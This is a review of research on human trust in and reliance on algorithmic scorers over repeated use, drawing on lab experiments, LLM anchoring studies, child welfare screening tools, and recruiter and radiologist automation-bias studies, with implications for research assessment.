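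Four published figures moved the price up or down by less than €10, and a random shock could then move it by up to €30 either way. The algorithm calculated the effect of the four figures correctly, but the shock sometimes reversed the direction, so the algorithm was right 70% of the time. Nobody could do better except by luck. The students knew this success rate from the start, and people who guessed by intuition could expect to be right about half the time. After each round, everyone saw the price change, their earnings so far and what they would have earned by always using the algorithm.

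| Rounds | Choices in favour of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | 25% |
| 6–10 | 42% |
| 11–15 | 46% |
| 36–40 | 51% |

Between the first five rounds and the last five, 79 students increased their use of the algorithm, 17 reduced it and 47 did not change. Nearly all the increase came in the first 20 rounds. After that, the share of students using the algorithm levelled off at about half, even though the screen kept showing them how much they were losing.

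If every student who declined the algorithm was right half the time, the group's average accuracy rose from about 55% in the first five rounds to about 60% in the last five. Using the algorithm every time would have given 70%. Accuracy had to rise as students relied on the algorithm more, because its errors were random and nobody could learn to spot them. The best strategy was therefore never to overrule it. An assessor's task is harder because she has to work out which scores to reject.

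Filiz and colleagues believe that feedback taught the students to judge their own ability more realistically. The experiment can't confirm this, because every student received the same feedback and pay. A group that played 40 rounds without feedback might also have come to use the algorithm more, perhaps because predicting share prices became tedious. The students also didn't rate their confidence during the task, so we don't know whether their trust increased along with their reliance.

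### Do the results conflict?

| | What people knew about accuracy | Alternative to the algorithm | Share choosing the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 2015 | Nothing, or 10 to 15 results | Own or a stranger's predictions | Lower among those who saw its results |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 2016 | Average error | Own predictions | 32–47% if fixed, 68–76% if adjustable |
| Logg and colleagues | Nothing | Another person's advice | 75% |
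| Filiz and colleagues | Success rate, then every result | Own predictions | 25% at first, 51% at the end |

Differences in what people knew and what else they could choose explain most of the apparent conflict. People tended to favour an algorithm when they knew nothing about its accuracy and were less keen when they knew it made mistakes, whether they had watched the mistakes or only heard how common they were. In the experiment by Filiz and colleagues, only 28% chose the algorithm in the first round, before they had seen it get anything wrong. The tasks differed too much for an exact comparison, but simply publishing a scorer's average accuracy doesn't look like a reliable way to overcome aversion.

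It is harder to explain why experience reduced people's use of the model in 2015 and increased it in 2021. The number of rounds can't be the only reason, because about half of the German students were using the algorithm by the ninth round, while participants in the MBA study turned against the model after watching 15 predictions. A larger advantage for the algorithm can't be the only reason either, because people turned away from the model that halved their errors in the air passenger task.

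Three other differences may have mattered. The German students had money at stake in every round, whereas the 2015 participants practised without pay. The students could try the algorithm for one round and change their minds in the next, while the 2015 participants had to make a single binding choice. The students also saw a running total of what the algorithm would have earned them, while the 2015 participants saw one prediction after another and had to work out for themselves whether they or the algorithm was doing better. The running total seems the most promising feature for institutions because it compares the algorithm's record with the person's own in a single figure. None of the experiments varied these features separately, so this remains a guess.

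Institutions could also address the belief that only people learn. Chacón, Kausel and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing algorithm aversion*, found that people were more willing to use an algorithm when it was labelled as learning, meaning that its predictions became more precise over time. Such a label would suit the REF's active learning proposal, where the program would retrain after each batch, but it would mislead assessors if the scorer stayed the same throughout the exercise.

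The experiments from 2015 to 2021 all used formulas or averages that produced a number without an explanation. An LLM can also give reasons for its score. People may forgive a mistake more easily if it comes with a plausible explanation, but they may also find more to object to.

A running total like the one the German students saw requires a true result after each judgement. An MBA programme could eventually compare its predictions with how its students did, though only for the applicants it had admitted, while a REF panel has no true result to compare its judgements with.

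## Laboratory studies of trust over repeated decisions

An institution that introduces a scorer can usually tell assessors how accurate it was in tests, and sometimes how accurate it has been since. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) studied how people combine these two figures in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. They ran three experiments with 3,793 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

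Each participant predicted the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each date, participants read about the two people, including how one had rated the other, and predicted whether the rater wanted a second date. They then saw a model's yes-or-no prediction and could change their answer. After 20 dates, a screen showed them their own accuracy and the model's as percentages. They never learned the outcome of any particular date.

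### Stated and observed accuracy

In the first experiment, the researchers told each of 1,994 people that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, or told them nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same predictions, and the model was right on 80% of the first 20 dates.

Before the feedback screen, people who had been told the model was 90% or 95% accurate generally switched to its answer more often than the others. Those who had been told 70% behaved much like those who had been given no figure. Announcing an accuracy of about 70%, which the 2022 REF scorer reached in its best units, might therefore change assessors' behaviour very little.

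Before the feedback, the stated figure accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched, and afterwards for 1.4%. Its effect on people's reported trust shrank similarly. Paying 10 cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

The other two experiments varied what people saw on the feedback screen:

| People | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy | Result after the feedback |
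|---|---|---|---|
| 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% or 100% | Stated accuracy still mattered after a perfect record, but had no detectable effect after 55% |
| 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | People switched more often after seeing a better record, whatever the stated accuracy |

In the last experiment, the stated figure still had some effect when the model got only 55% right. Yin and colleagues suspect this was because the two stated figures were further apart.

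People in every group of the first experiment agreed with the model more often after the feedback, even those who had been told it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. Yin and colleagues think this happened because participants compared the model's record with their own, and only 68 of the 1,994 had done at least as well. The German students who saw a running total of what their algorithm would have earned them also came to use it more. However, every participant in the dating experiment saw the feedback screen, so some of the increase there could have come from growing used to the task.

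The one exception was people who had heard that the model was 90% accurate and then saw 55% accuracy. They did not switch more often, even if their own record was worse than the model's. The large gap between the promised and actual accuracy may have put them off.

A short record can also misrepresent a scorer's accuracy. A scorer that is right 80% of the time will, by chance, get 13 or fewer of 20 cases right about one time in eleven. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend telling people how uncertain such an accuracy figure is.

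### Early errors

The feedback screen hid the order of the model's errors, but an assessor who sees each error as it happens may react differently to early and late ones. In work published in 2023 and 2024, Kahr and colleagues studied trust in AI advice over a series of legal decisions. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) reports their finding that trust changed during the series and depended on the accuracy of the advice, the type of explanation and the timing of errors. Biswas and colleagues cite Kahr and colleagues as finding that accuracy and previous experience with the AI strongly affected reliance.

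If the timing of errors matters, two assessors who see a scorer make the same errors in a different order could trust it to different degrees. The REF's active learning proposal would create an awkward order, because assessors who saw the program's predictions would see many of the worst ones early.

### Who changes their mind

Many people don't report a change in their opinion of the AI, even when they learn the right answer every time. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed participants' ratings of the AI's future accuracy, given after each of ten decisions about grammar, ten about travel plans and ten about images, and found that the ratings were mostly unchanged.

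People were more likely to change their rating when the outcome was further from what they had expected. They were also somewhat more likely to change it after an AI error than after an equally surprising success. They changed it about 37% of the time in each of the first three decisions on a task, and 29% to 33% of the time after that. When they did change it, a success left the rating about 19 points higher on the 100-point scale than an error would have.

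Some people never changed their rating in all 30 decisions. They had received outcomes just as surprising as everyone else's, so a lack of evidence does not explain it. Nor had they been right from the beginning:

| | Average error in rating at the start | Average error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Never changed their rating | 29.5 points | 29.5 points |
| Changed it at least once | 30.5 points | 21.1 points |

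Knowledge of AI, enjoyment of thinking, general trust in automation and self-confidence did not predict whose ratings would stay flat during a task. People whose ratings stayed flat on one task were more likely to have flat ratings on another, but many had them on only one. A questionnaire therefore probably wouldn't identify the assessors who would fail to learn from experience. An institution could look for flat ratings instead, although people who give them may have changed their minds without reporting it.

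### When nobody learns the right answer

Peer reviewers rarely receive any of this feedback. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, used the same dating task to study how people judge a model without feedback. In their first experiment, which had 301 participants, they chose the first 20 dates from cases that earlier participants had felt sure about and that at least 80% of them had answered the same way. The majority's answer was right on 14 and wrong on 6.

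Lu and Yin then set up three models. All three were right on 14 of the 20 dates, but they agreed with the majority to different degrees:

| Agreement with the majority | Majority's errors it repeated | Errors of its own |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 0 |
| 70% | 3 | 3 |
| 40% | 0 | 6 |

The model that always agreed with the majority could not have corrected any of the majority's six mistakes, while the one that agreed least could have corrected them all. Participants still thought the model that always agreed was more accurate, and they trusted it more.

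They then predicted ten harder dates, on which all three models gave identical answers. People whose model had agreed with them most switched to its answer more often than people whose model had agreed with them least, by about half a standard deviation. They were also more likely to end up with the model's answer when it was wrong.

In peer review, an assessor who saw the 2022 REF scorer match her scores on easy articles could easily start to follow it on harder ones, where it may be less accurate.

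In a second experiment, with 466 people, the researchers disclosed the model's accuracy on the first 20 dates before participants went on to the harder ones. Participants then followed a model with 80% accuracy more than one with 50%, and their earlier level of agreement with the model no longer had a detectable effect on how much they followed it. Those who had mostly agreed with the 80% model still rated it as more competent, but they did not follow it more. Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed with an accurate model began to doubt their own ability.

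A third experiment, with 402 people and no feedback, varied how sure people felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model. When people had agreed with the model on cases they felt sure about, disagreeing with it on other such cases made them rely on it less. When they had agreed with it only on cases they felt unsure about, how sure they felt when they disagreed had no detectable effect on their reliance. This evidence is weaker because the researchers excluded 94 people for agreeing with the model too often, which may have made the randomly assigned groups less comparable.

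### How agreement can mislead

A scorer that often agrees with a good assessor is probably doing something right, but the rate of agreement also depends on whether the two make the same mistakes.

Suppose again that an assessor is right on 80 of 100 articles and a scorer on 70, but that there are now three possible grades. If their errors are independent, both are right on 56 articles and both are wrong on 6. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the two wrong grades, they give the same wrong grade on half of those 6. They therefore agree on 59. In general:

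agreement = a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − s) / (g − 1)

Here *a* is the assessor's accuracy, *s* is the scorer's accuracy and *g* is the number of grades. If the assessor treats her own grades as correct, she will think the scorer is right 59% of the time, when it is actually right 70% of the time.

Now suppose the scorer gives the same wrong grade as the assessor on 15 of her 20 errors, and agrees with her on 65 of the 80 articles she gets right. In total, they agree on 80 articles. The scorer is right on those 65 and on the 5 articles that only she gets wrong, so its accuracy is still 70%.

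| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 65 |
| Both give the same wrong grade | 3 | 15 |
| **Total agreement** | **59** | **80** |
| Only the assessor right | 24 | 15 |
| Only the scorer right | 14 | 5 |
| Both wrong, with different grades | 3 | 0 |
| **Scorer's accuracy** | **70** | **70** |

The scorer with shared errors seems much better but can improve the assessor's score less. If she knew exactly when to follow it, she could raise her score from 80 to 85, compared with 94 if the errors were independent. Always following either scorer would lower her score to 70, and she would be more likely to do this with the one that shares her errors, because its agreement would increase her trust.

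Knowing her own accuracy would not protect her. If she knew she was right 80% of the time and assumed the errors were independent, she could use the formula to work back from 59 matches to the scorer's true accuracy of 70%. With 80 matches, the same calculation gives 100%, because a perfect scorer would match her on exactly the 80 articles she gets right.

### Scorers trained on a panel's own scores

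A scorer trained on a panel's scores is likely to share some of the panel's errors, because it is trained to match those scores whether or not they are right. It can learn to predict habitual errors but not careless slips. If a panel consistently undervalues articles on a certain subject and the scorer can identify that subject, it will learn to undervalue them too.

Publishing the scorer's accuracy would not solve this. Lu and Yin's second experiment measured accuracy against the real outcomes of the dates. The REF study could only compare the scorer with the panels, so its accuracy figures are rates of agreement. A scorer that learned more of a panel's bad habits would appear more accurate.

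It is unclear how many such habits the 2022 scorer learned. Its developers suspected that panels marked down large clinical trials with negative results. If panels did, the scorer had not learned to do the same.

The problem could grow from one exercise to the next. If panel members saw the scorer's predictions and moved their scores towards them, a new scorer trained on those scores would learn partly from the old scorer's output. Agreement between the panel and the scorer could rise even if neither was any closer to the right grade. To detect this, an institution would need scores from experts who had not seen the predictions, preferably including some from outside the panel.

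### Telling an LLM the assessor's score

An LLM not trained on a panel's scores avoids this problem. But an assessor can create a similar one by giving the model her tentative score and asking whether that score is right.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight LLMs to score 20 short texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts described the text as a revision, numbered the attempt and gave a randomly chosen earlier score below 4. Seven of the eight models gave reliably lower scores with this information than without it. The average drop for those seven ranged from 0.03 to 0.71 points and was largest for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

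The prompts that gave the earlier score also added the attempt number, so the design does not isolate the effect of the score. In one check on a piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave lower scores when it received an earlier score, but an earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. The model may have reacted more to the signs of a previous rejection than to the number. The researchers tested only low earlier scores, so we don't know whether a high one would have raised the models' ratings.

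Kapetanovic and colleagues found a similar effect on real business messages that people had sorted into three categories. On 219 of these messages, GPT-4.1 chose the right category 76% of the time on its own and 68% when the prompt included a wrong earlier answer. Warning the model to ignore such information prevented this loss of accuracy. In a separate test of numerical scores on a single text, the same warning did not help, and asking the model to reason step by step made the drop larger. They recommend leaving earlier scores out of the prompt where possible.

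Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, studied a case closer to the REF. Three LLMs reviewed 98 research outputs in health subjects, which specialists had scored from 1 to 4 for a university's internal assessment. Including the human score in the prompt made the models' scores more accurate in every setting tested. The largest model matched the human score 64% of the time without seeing it and 84% of the time with it.

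The supplied score had a fairly weak effect on the models' final score in this test. When Preiss and Yang supplied each score from 1 to 4 in turn, the final score matched the supplied one in 32% of cases, compared with the 25% expected if the models had ignored it.

Some of the written reasons changed along with the scores. When a model had scored an output too low and the supplied score corrected it, its review usually contained more praise and less criticism than before. When a model had scored an output too high and then lowered its score, its review usually contained fewer claims of novelty or world-leading quality, but still missed most of the weaknesses human reviewers had identified. On a scale where 1 means a review covered every human criticism, these reviews averaged 0.24, compared with 0.20 where the score stayed too high.

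Preiss and Yang used other language models to classify the review text, and those classifications may contain errors. LLM reviews also vary between attempts, so some of the corrections might have happened without the supplied score. The LLMs in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

An assessor who reveals her tentative score should therefore not treat the model's agreement as independent support, even if the model explains its score convincingly. Suppose the scorer with independent errors adopted her grade on 20 of the 41 articles where the two would have differed. They would then agree on 79 articles instead of 59, but she would have learned nothing about the articles. She can avoid this by keeping her score out of the prompt. She should also write it down before reading the model's, since anchoring affects people too.

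## Child welfare screeners and logistics staff who used a system in their daily work

Most laboratory participants used a model in only one session. Social workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a scorer since August 2016 to help decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. Researchers have analysed thousands of these decisions and observed the staff at work. After about five years of use, staff said they disagreed with the score less often than they used to, but in general they still distrusted it.

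### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

When someone reports a concern about a child, a call screener takes the call, looks up the family's records and recommends whether the county should investigate ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). A supervisor makes the final decision. Both can see a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. A higher score means a greater chance that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years.

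The tool calculates the score from hundreds of facts in county databases, such as earlier reports about the family, criminal history and mental health treatment. Since 2018 it has also used the broad type of allegation, but it can't use the details of the call. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and showed whichever score was higher. The county dropped this second prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse.

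The REF scorer predicted the grades that assessors would give, whereas this tool predicts an event that the county can later check. However, that event depends partly on the screener's decision, because an investigation can lead to a removal. If a screener sends a case for investigation because of a high score and a judge later removes the child, the score looks right, even though nobody knows what would have happened without the investigation.

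In the tool's first years, a removal score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" investigation, which only a supervisor could override. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) set out the newer rules in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*:

- If the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, the default is to investigate.
- If the score is 1 to 12 and all the children are 7 or older, the default is not to investigate.

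In these cases the screener sees a high-risk or low-risk label instead of a number. Supervisors can change the default and regularly do. The investigators who visit families never see the score. An undated county web page, *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, still describes the tool as in use.

### Wrong scores in real cases

In the tool's first year, a fault in its database queries replaced some facts about families with zeros. Staff therefore saw some wrong scores, though most scores were correct or close to correct. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used data on 11,802 reports to compare the displayed scores with recalculated ones and find out whether staff had followed the wrong scores.

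Staff changed which reports they investigated after the tool arrived. They still investigated about 45% of reports overall, but among cases with a correct removal score of 18 or more, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The screeners did not follow the displayed score blindly. They sent out for investigation 66% of the cases that the tool flagged as mandatory, but only 57% of those it had flagged by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent out almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The findings supported these choices, as investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families they visited in that range.

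This is some of the best evidence that professionals can tell good scores from bad ones in real work, but a "correct" score here is only what the tool would have produced from the right data, and it may still have been wrong about the child. Staff could also look up the same records that the tool had misread, so a screener who ignored the score and read them carefully would appear to catch the tool's errors without noticing them.

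Among cases that deserved a mandatory flag, staff investigated roughly the same share whether the displayed score was high or low. They therefore seem to have investigated even the cases with low displayed scores more often than similar cases before the tool was introduced. The displayed score can't explain that increase. The tool may have prompted staff to read family histories more closely, or something else may have changed at the time, although De-Arteaga and colleagues knew of no policy change.

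We also can't say how much over-reliance the mistaken flags caused. Staff investigated 57% of those cases, but nobody knows how many they would have investigated without the flag.

### What staff worked out for themselves

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. Most knew very little about how the AI tool worked, even after years of using it. The county had published detailed documentation online but deliberately told its own staff little, because the tool's designers feared that staff would manipulate the data to get the scores they wanted.

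Child welfare staff guessed a family's score before running the tool, and they ran it with and without a particular relative to see how the score changed. When a score surprised them, they discussed it with colleagues.

By using the tool, child welfare workers learned correctly that earlier reports and younger children tended to raise the score. But they also believed that more people in a report always raised it, when a larger number of children lowered it. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data. Experiences like this made some workers think the tool was unreliable, and one screener compared using it to "religious faith". Keeping the score's calculation secret may not have prevented manipulation, since one worker was wary of entering too many types of allegation if they might raise the score unfairly.

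The staff also had information about families that the tool lacked. In one case, the score seemed high because the data included a father who was in jail and had no contact with his child. In another, the score was low because the tool had no record of visits from a relative who was a cause for concern. Parents in custody disputes sometimes reported each other repeatedly, which pushed up the score even if the child was safe.

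Staff therefore learned a good deal from experience about when to doubt a score, but much less about how often the tool was right, because they judged it largely by their own view of each case. They also disagreed with the tool's purpose. They wanted to know whether a child was safe now, and many saw little use in a prediction about the next two years.

### Pressure to agree

Some staff followed scores they did not believe. They knew that an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often they overrode mandatory investigations, and they suspected an unspoken limit. They also had to explain each override in writing, which they found tedious. When they used these explanations to point out flaws in the tool, the people who replied usually defended the score.

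Staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they disagreed with the tool less often than before and discussed its flaws less with each other. They had got used to it and given up hope that their feedback would improve it. An institution that looked only at how often staff overrode the tool might mistake this resignation for growing confidence.

This account relies on what a few people at one office remembered. The tool and the staff had changed over the years, and either change could have reduced disagreement. To separate these causes from the effect of pressure, researchers would need to compare this office with a similar one where nobody monitored overrides.

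People were not always aware of how much they relied on the score. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched the same screener switch from recommending no investigation to recommending one after seeing a high score. The screener said "I have to recommend it", though the score was not high enough to make an investigation mandatory.

All four supervisors and four of the screeners found the score useful in some situations, and said they consulted it when they were unsure or, in one case, in a hurry. They generally disregarded scores in the middle of the range, which gave them little help with uncertain cases.

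### Effects on racial disparities

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. The shares of Black and white children investigated would have differed by 20 percentage points under this policy, compared with 9 points for staff using the tool. After the county supplied better data, the same team repeated its calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

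| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Staff therefore prevented a large increase in the gap, but it still ended up close to its level before the tool. The hypothetical policy would also have investigated more children than the staff did, which could widen the gap by itself. This is probably not the whole explanation, because investigating only the 26% of children with a mandatory flag would still have produced a gap of 11.7 points.

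A smaller gap does not prove the decisions were better, since the true risk may differ between groups. The first analysis found the tool alone 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff using it, while the second found the tool alone 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which was better, even at predicting the outcomes the tool was built to predict.

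Rittenhouse and colleagues (2026) found that introducing the tool reduced racial disparities in both investigations and removals from home. According to the county's summary of a 2023 version of the paper, they used reports that the tool did not affect as a comparison group. This makes their evidence of the tool's effect stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, although two of that version's authors had helped develop the tool.

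### Two randomised trials in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested whether a similar tool made children safer in Larimer County, Colorado. Teams of about five social workers there meet each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. In a total sample of 4,681, the researchers randomly selected the families for which a team could consult the score. Teams consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions.

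Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams' discussion notes suggest that the score drew their attention to other information, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. The reduction did not come from investigating more of the children with high scores, so a measure of how closely the teams followed the score would have missed much of the benefit.

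Grimon and Mills also estimated that the teams with the tool made better decisions than the tool would have made alone. They could not test this directly, because letting the tool decide was neither legal nor practical.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) recorded and analysed team discussions of 207 reports in Douglas County, also in Colorado. The team could see a score for a random subset of the reports. The social workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they usually explained it away by saying the tool gave too much weight to the past or lacked context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision.

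The two trials may not conflict. If a score mainly affects which facts people discuss, it could improve decisions without anyone visibly changing their mind after seeing it. The Douglas recordings were also made soon after the tool was introduced, when staff had little experience with it. COVID disruption left the wider Douglas trial too small to detect effects on children.

The Douglas tool also shows why experience can mislead users about a tool's accuracy. A child with the highest score, 20, had a 35% chance of being removed from home within two years. Even if the scores were perfectly accurate, about two in three of these children would stay at home, and a social worker who remembered those cases could easily conclude that the scores were too high. To judge the tool fairly, she would need to see the outcomes for many children with the same score.

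Neither trial was designed to test whether familiarity changes trust. Such a test would require tracking the same people's confidence and decisions from the day the tool was introduced, preferably alongside a group that received it later.

### Logistics experts whose trust grew

Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2025), in *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, interviewed logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, in some cases since its introduction. The experts had come to trust the system, although they pointed out clear imperfections in it.

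This is closer to what the REF focus group participant expected than anything from Allegheny County. But interviews record only how people describe the change, and memories of several years are less reliable than ratings collected at the time. People who never came to trust the system may also have moved to other jobs, which would make trust seem to grow more than it did.

Inconsistent behaviour and frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted the experts' trust by making the system harder to understand and control. Daily users may like the idea of a system that learns, as Chacón and colleagues' participants did, but dislike having to relearn when to rely on it. A REF scorer that was retrained after every batch of articles could cause the same problem.

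Trust grew in logistics but not in Allegheny County, perhaps because the logistics experts saw the consequences of a plan sooner than screeners see what happens to a child. The experts may also have felt freer to reject the system's decisions. These explanations are guesses, since the two studies differ in almost every respect.

### When an override shows good judgement

The logistics experts sometimes overrode the system's decisions, even when they knew them to be correct, to protect their colleagues' well-being. These overrides had little to do with distrust, though researchers in a laboratory study would count them as under-reliance. One Allegheny supervisor decided against investigating a family with a score of 13, partly to avoid overburdening the investigators. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn against treating reliance as trust in child welfare, because risk is only one of several things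 screeners must consider.

The number of overrides is therefore weak evidence of whether trust is calibrated. People may rarely override a scorer because it is accurate or because they are afraid to disagree, and may often override it because they distrust it or have information it lacks. Overriding wrong scores more often than right ones, as Allegheny's staff did during the fault, would be better evidence of calibrated trust.

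Most institutions won't have a system fault to study, but they could ask other assessors to judge a sample of cases, including both overrides and agreements, without seeing the score. Allegheny County plans to tell its screeners when their overrides improve or weaken their performance. Its records alone can't always show this, because the county never learns what an investigation would have found in a family it did not visit.

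### What long use does to an assessor's skill

The staff who caught the wrong scores in Allegheny County had learned to assess families before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people hired later would do as well. By the time Kawakami and colleagues visited, four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool. The research in Allegheny has not settled whether these screeners read family records less carefully than their longer-serving colleagues or have learned just as much from the records.

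De Jong argues that researchers studying long-term use have examined whether people rely on AI appropriately but neglected whether they keep their own skills. With the machine's help, an assessor's results can stay good while her unaided judgement gets worse, and she may not notice. In one experiment he cites, people did better on a task with an LLM but became overconfident about their own accuracy.

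The effect may depend on how people use the machine. De Jong describes research on chess players in which some improved with AI feedback and others stagnated, depending on how they chose to use it. Prompts that make people think before accepting an answer are one possible safeguard, but he warns that people may learn to click through them. People may also come to depend on the prompts and stop questioning the machine when none appear.

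An institution could test whether assessors are losing skill by regularly giving them a few cases without the score. If their decisions on these cases got worse over time, that could be an early sign of lost skill, provided the cases had not become harder. In the Larimer County trial, teams from the same pool of workers similarly decided some cases with the tool and others without it.

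## Recruiters and radiologists who followed the machine too far

Allegheny's screeners noticed many of the wrong scores, but nobody could be certain which of their decisions were right. Researchers studying recruiters and radiologists have avoided this problem by using cases with known answers, and sometimes by planting the machine's errors. Their experiments are among the most cited evidence of automation bias in professionals.

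### Recruiters with better and worse AI

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job. They had to decide whether to interview each applicant based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' mathematics, so he knew which decisions were right. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

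He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AI systems, which were right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time. The instructions stated the system's accuracy. Recruiters judged four applications alone and eight with their group's AI system, if it had one, and learned after each application whether they had been right. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, which they judged without feedback.

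Dell'Acqua predicted that recruiters with the 85% system would check less and make worse decisions than those with the 75% system. The figures below combine the average for recruiters without AI with his estimates of how far the other groups differed from it.

| | No AI | 75% system | 85% system | Near-perfect system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
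| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

The groups differed most clearly in how long they spent on each application. Recruiters with the 75% system took about 50% longer than anyone else, while those with the 85% system took about as long as recruiters with no AI. The weaker system therefore seems to have made recruiters more careful, and there is little sign that the better one made them careless.

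The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The group with the weaker system did better on the measure that also counts recruiters' confidence in each decision, but the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that recruiters who accepted every recommendation from the 85% system would have been right 85% of the time. Because they decided for themselves when to follow it, they were right only 74% of the time. The rates in the table imply that, for every 100 applications, they went along with about 7 of the system's 15 errors but overruled about 18 of its 85 correct recommendations. Although the study is famous for over-reliance, its recruiters wrongly overruled the system more than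 twice as often as they wrongly followed it.

By the same calculation, users of the 75% system would have had to reject nearly all of its 25 errors and overrule about 23 of its 75 correct recommendations. People who are right 72% of the time on their own are unlikely to be that good at spotting errors, so the 53% figure may not measure simple agreement.

Collins also notes that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. People were told that the 85% system had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the 75% system had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Any of these words might have changed how hard people worked. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. In 2026, the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* still cited the study as a 2022 working paper.

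Dell'Acqua writes that recruiters with the weaker system learned to work with it better. But they outperformed the group without AI by 3.3 percentage points in the first half of the scored applications and 3.1 in the second, so any learning probably happened during practice. He also asked recruiters at the end whether they had trusted the recommendations. The paper doesn't report their answers, so we don't know whether their confidence in the AI changed.

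### Why people check a better machine less

Dell'Acqua's theory treats checking as a cost. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to an assessor and checking a case costs her *C*, but always reveals the right answer. If she checks, she ends up with 1 − *C*. If she accepts the machine's answer, she can expect *p*, the probability that it is right. She therefore checks only when

p < 1 − C

If *C* is 0.2, she checks any answer that is less than 80% likely to be right. When the machine is right 75% of the time, she checks its answers and is always right. When it is right 85% of the time, she accepts its answers and is wrong 15% of the time. The more accurate machine makes her decisions less accurate, even though she is acting sensibly given the effort checking takes. An institution that cares more about correct decisions than she does would want her to keep checking.

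An assessor's decision to check an AI scorer's work depends on how accurate she believes it is. If using the scorer raises her confidence in it from 75% to 85%, she will stop checking, even though the scorer is no better. She will also stop forming the independent judgements that might have shown her she was wrong to trust it. The REF focus group participant who expected confidence to grow through interaction saw that growth as an advantage, but in Dell'Acqua's model more confidence can lead to worse scores.

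In the model, checking always works, but the recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own. Replacing the 85%-accurate system's answer with their own would usually have been a mistake. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that in practice effort improves accuracy without making it perfect, but argues that a better machine could still lead to worse decisions.

The same assumption leads to his surprising result that underestimating a machine never does harm, because it only makes people check more. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people predicted worse than the model, and underestimating it did harm them. The assumption fits a REF panel member better than it fits the recruiters, because she could probably judge an article better than the 2022 scorer could. But reading an article takes far longer than twenty seconds, so she has more to gain by not reading it.

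### Radiologists shown wrong categories

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to the standard BI-RADS categories, which indicate how likely a finding is to be cancer. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

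| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

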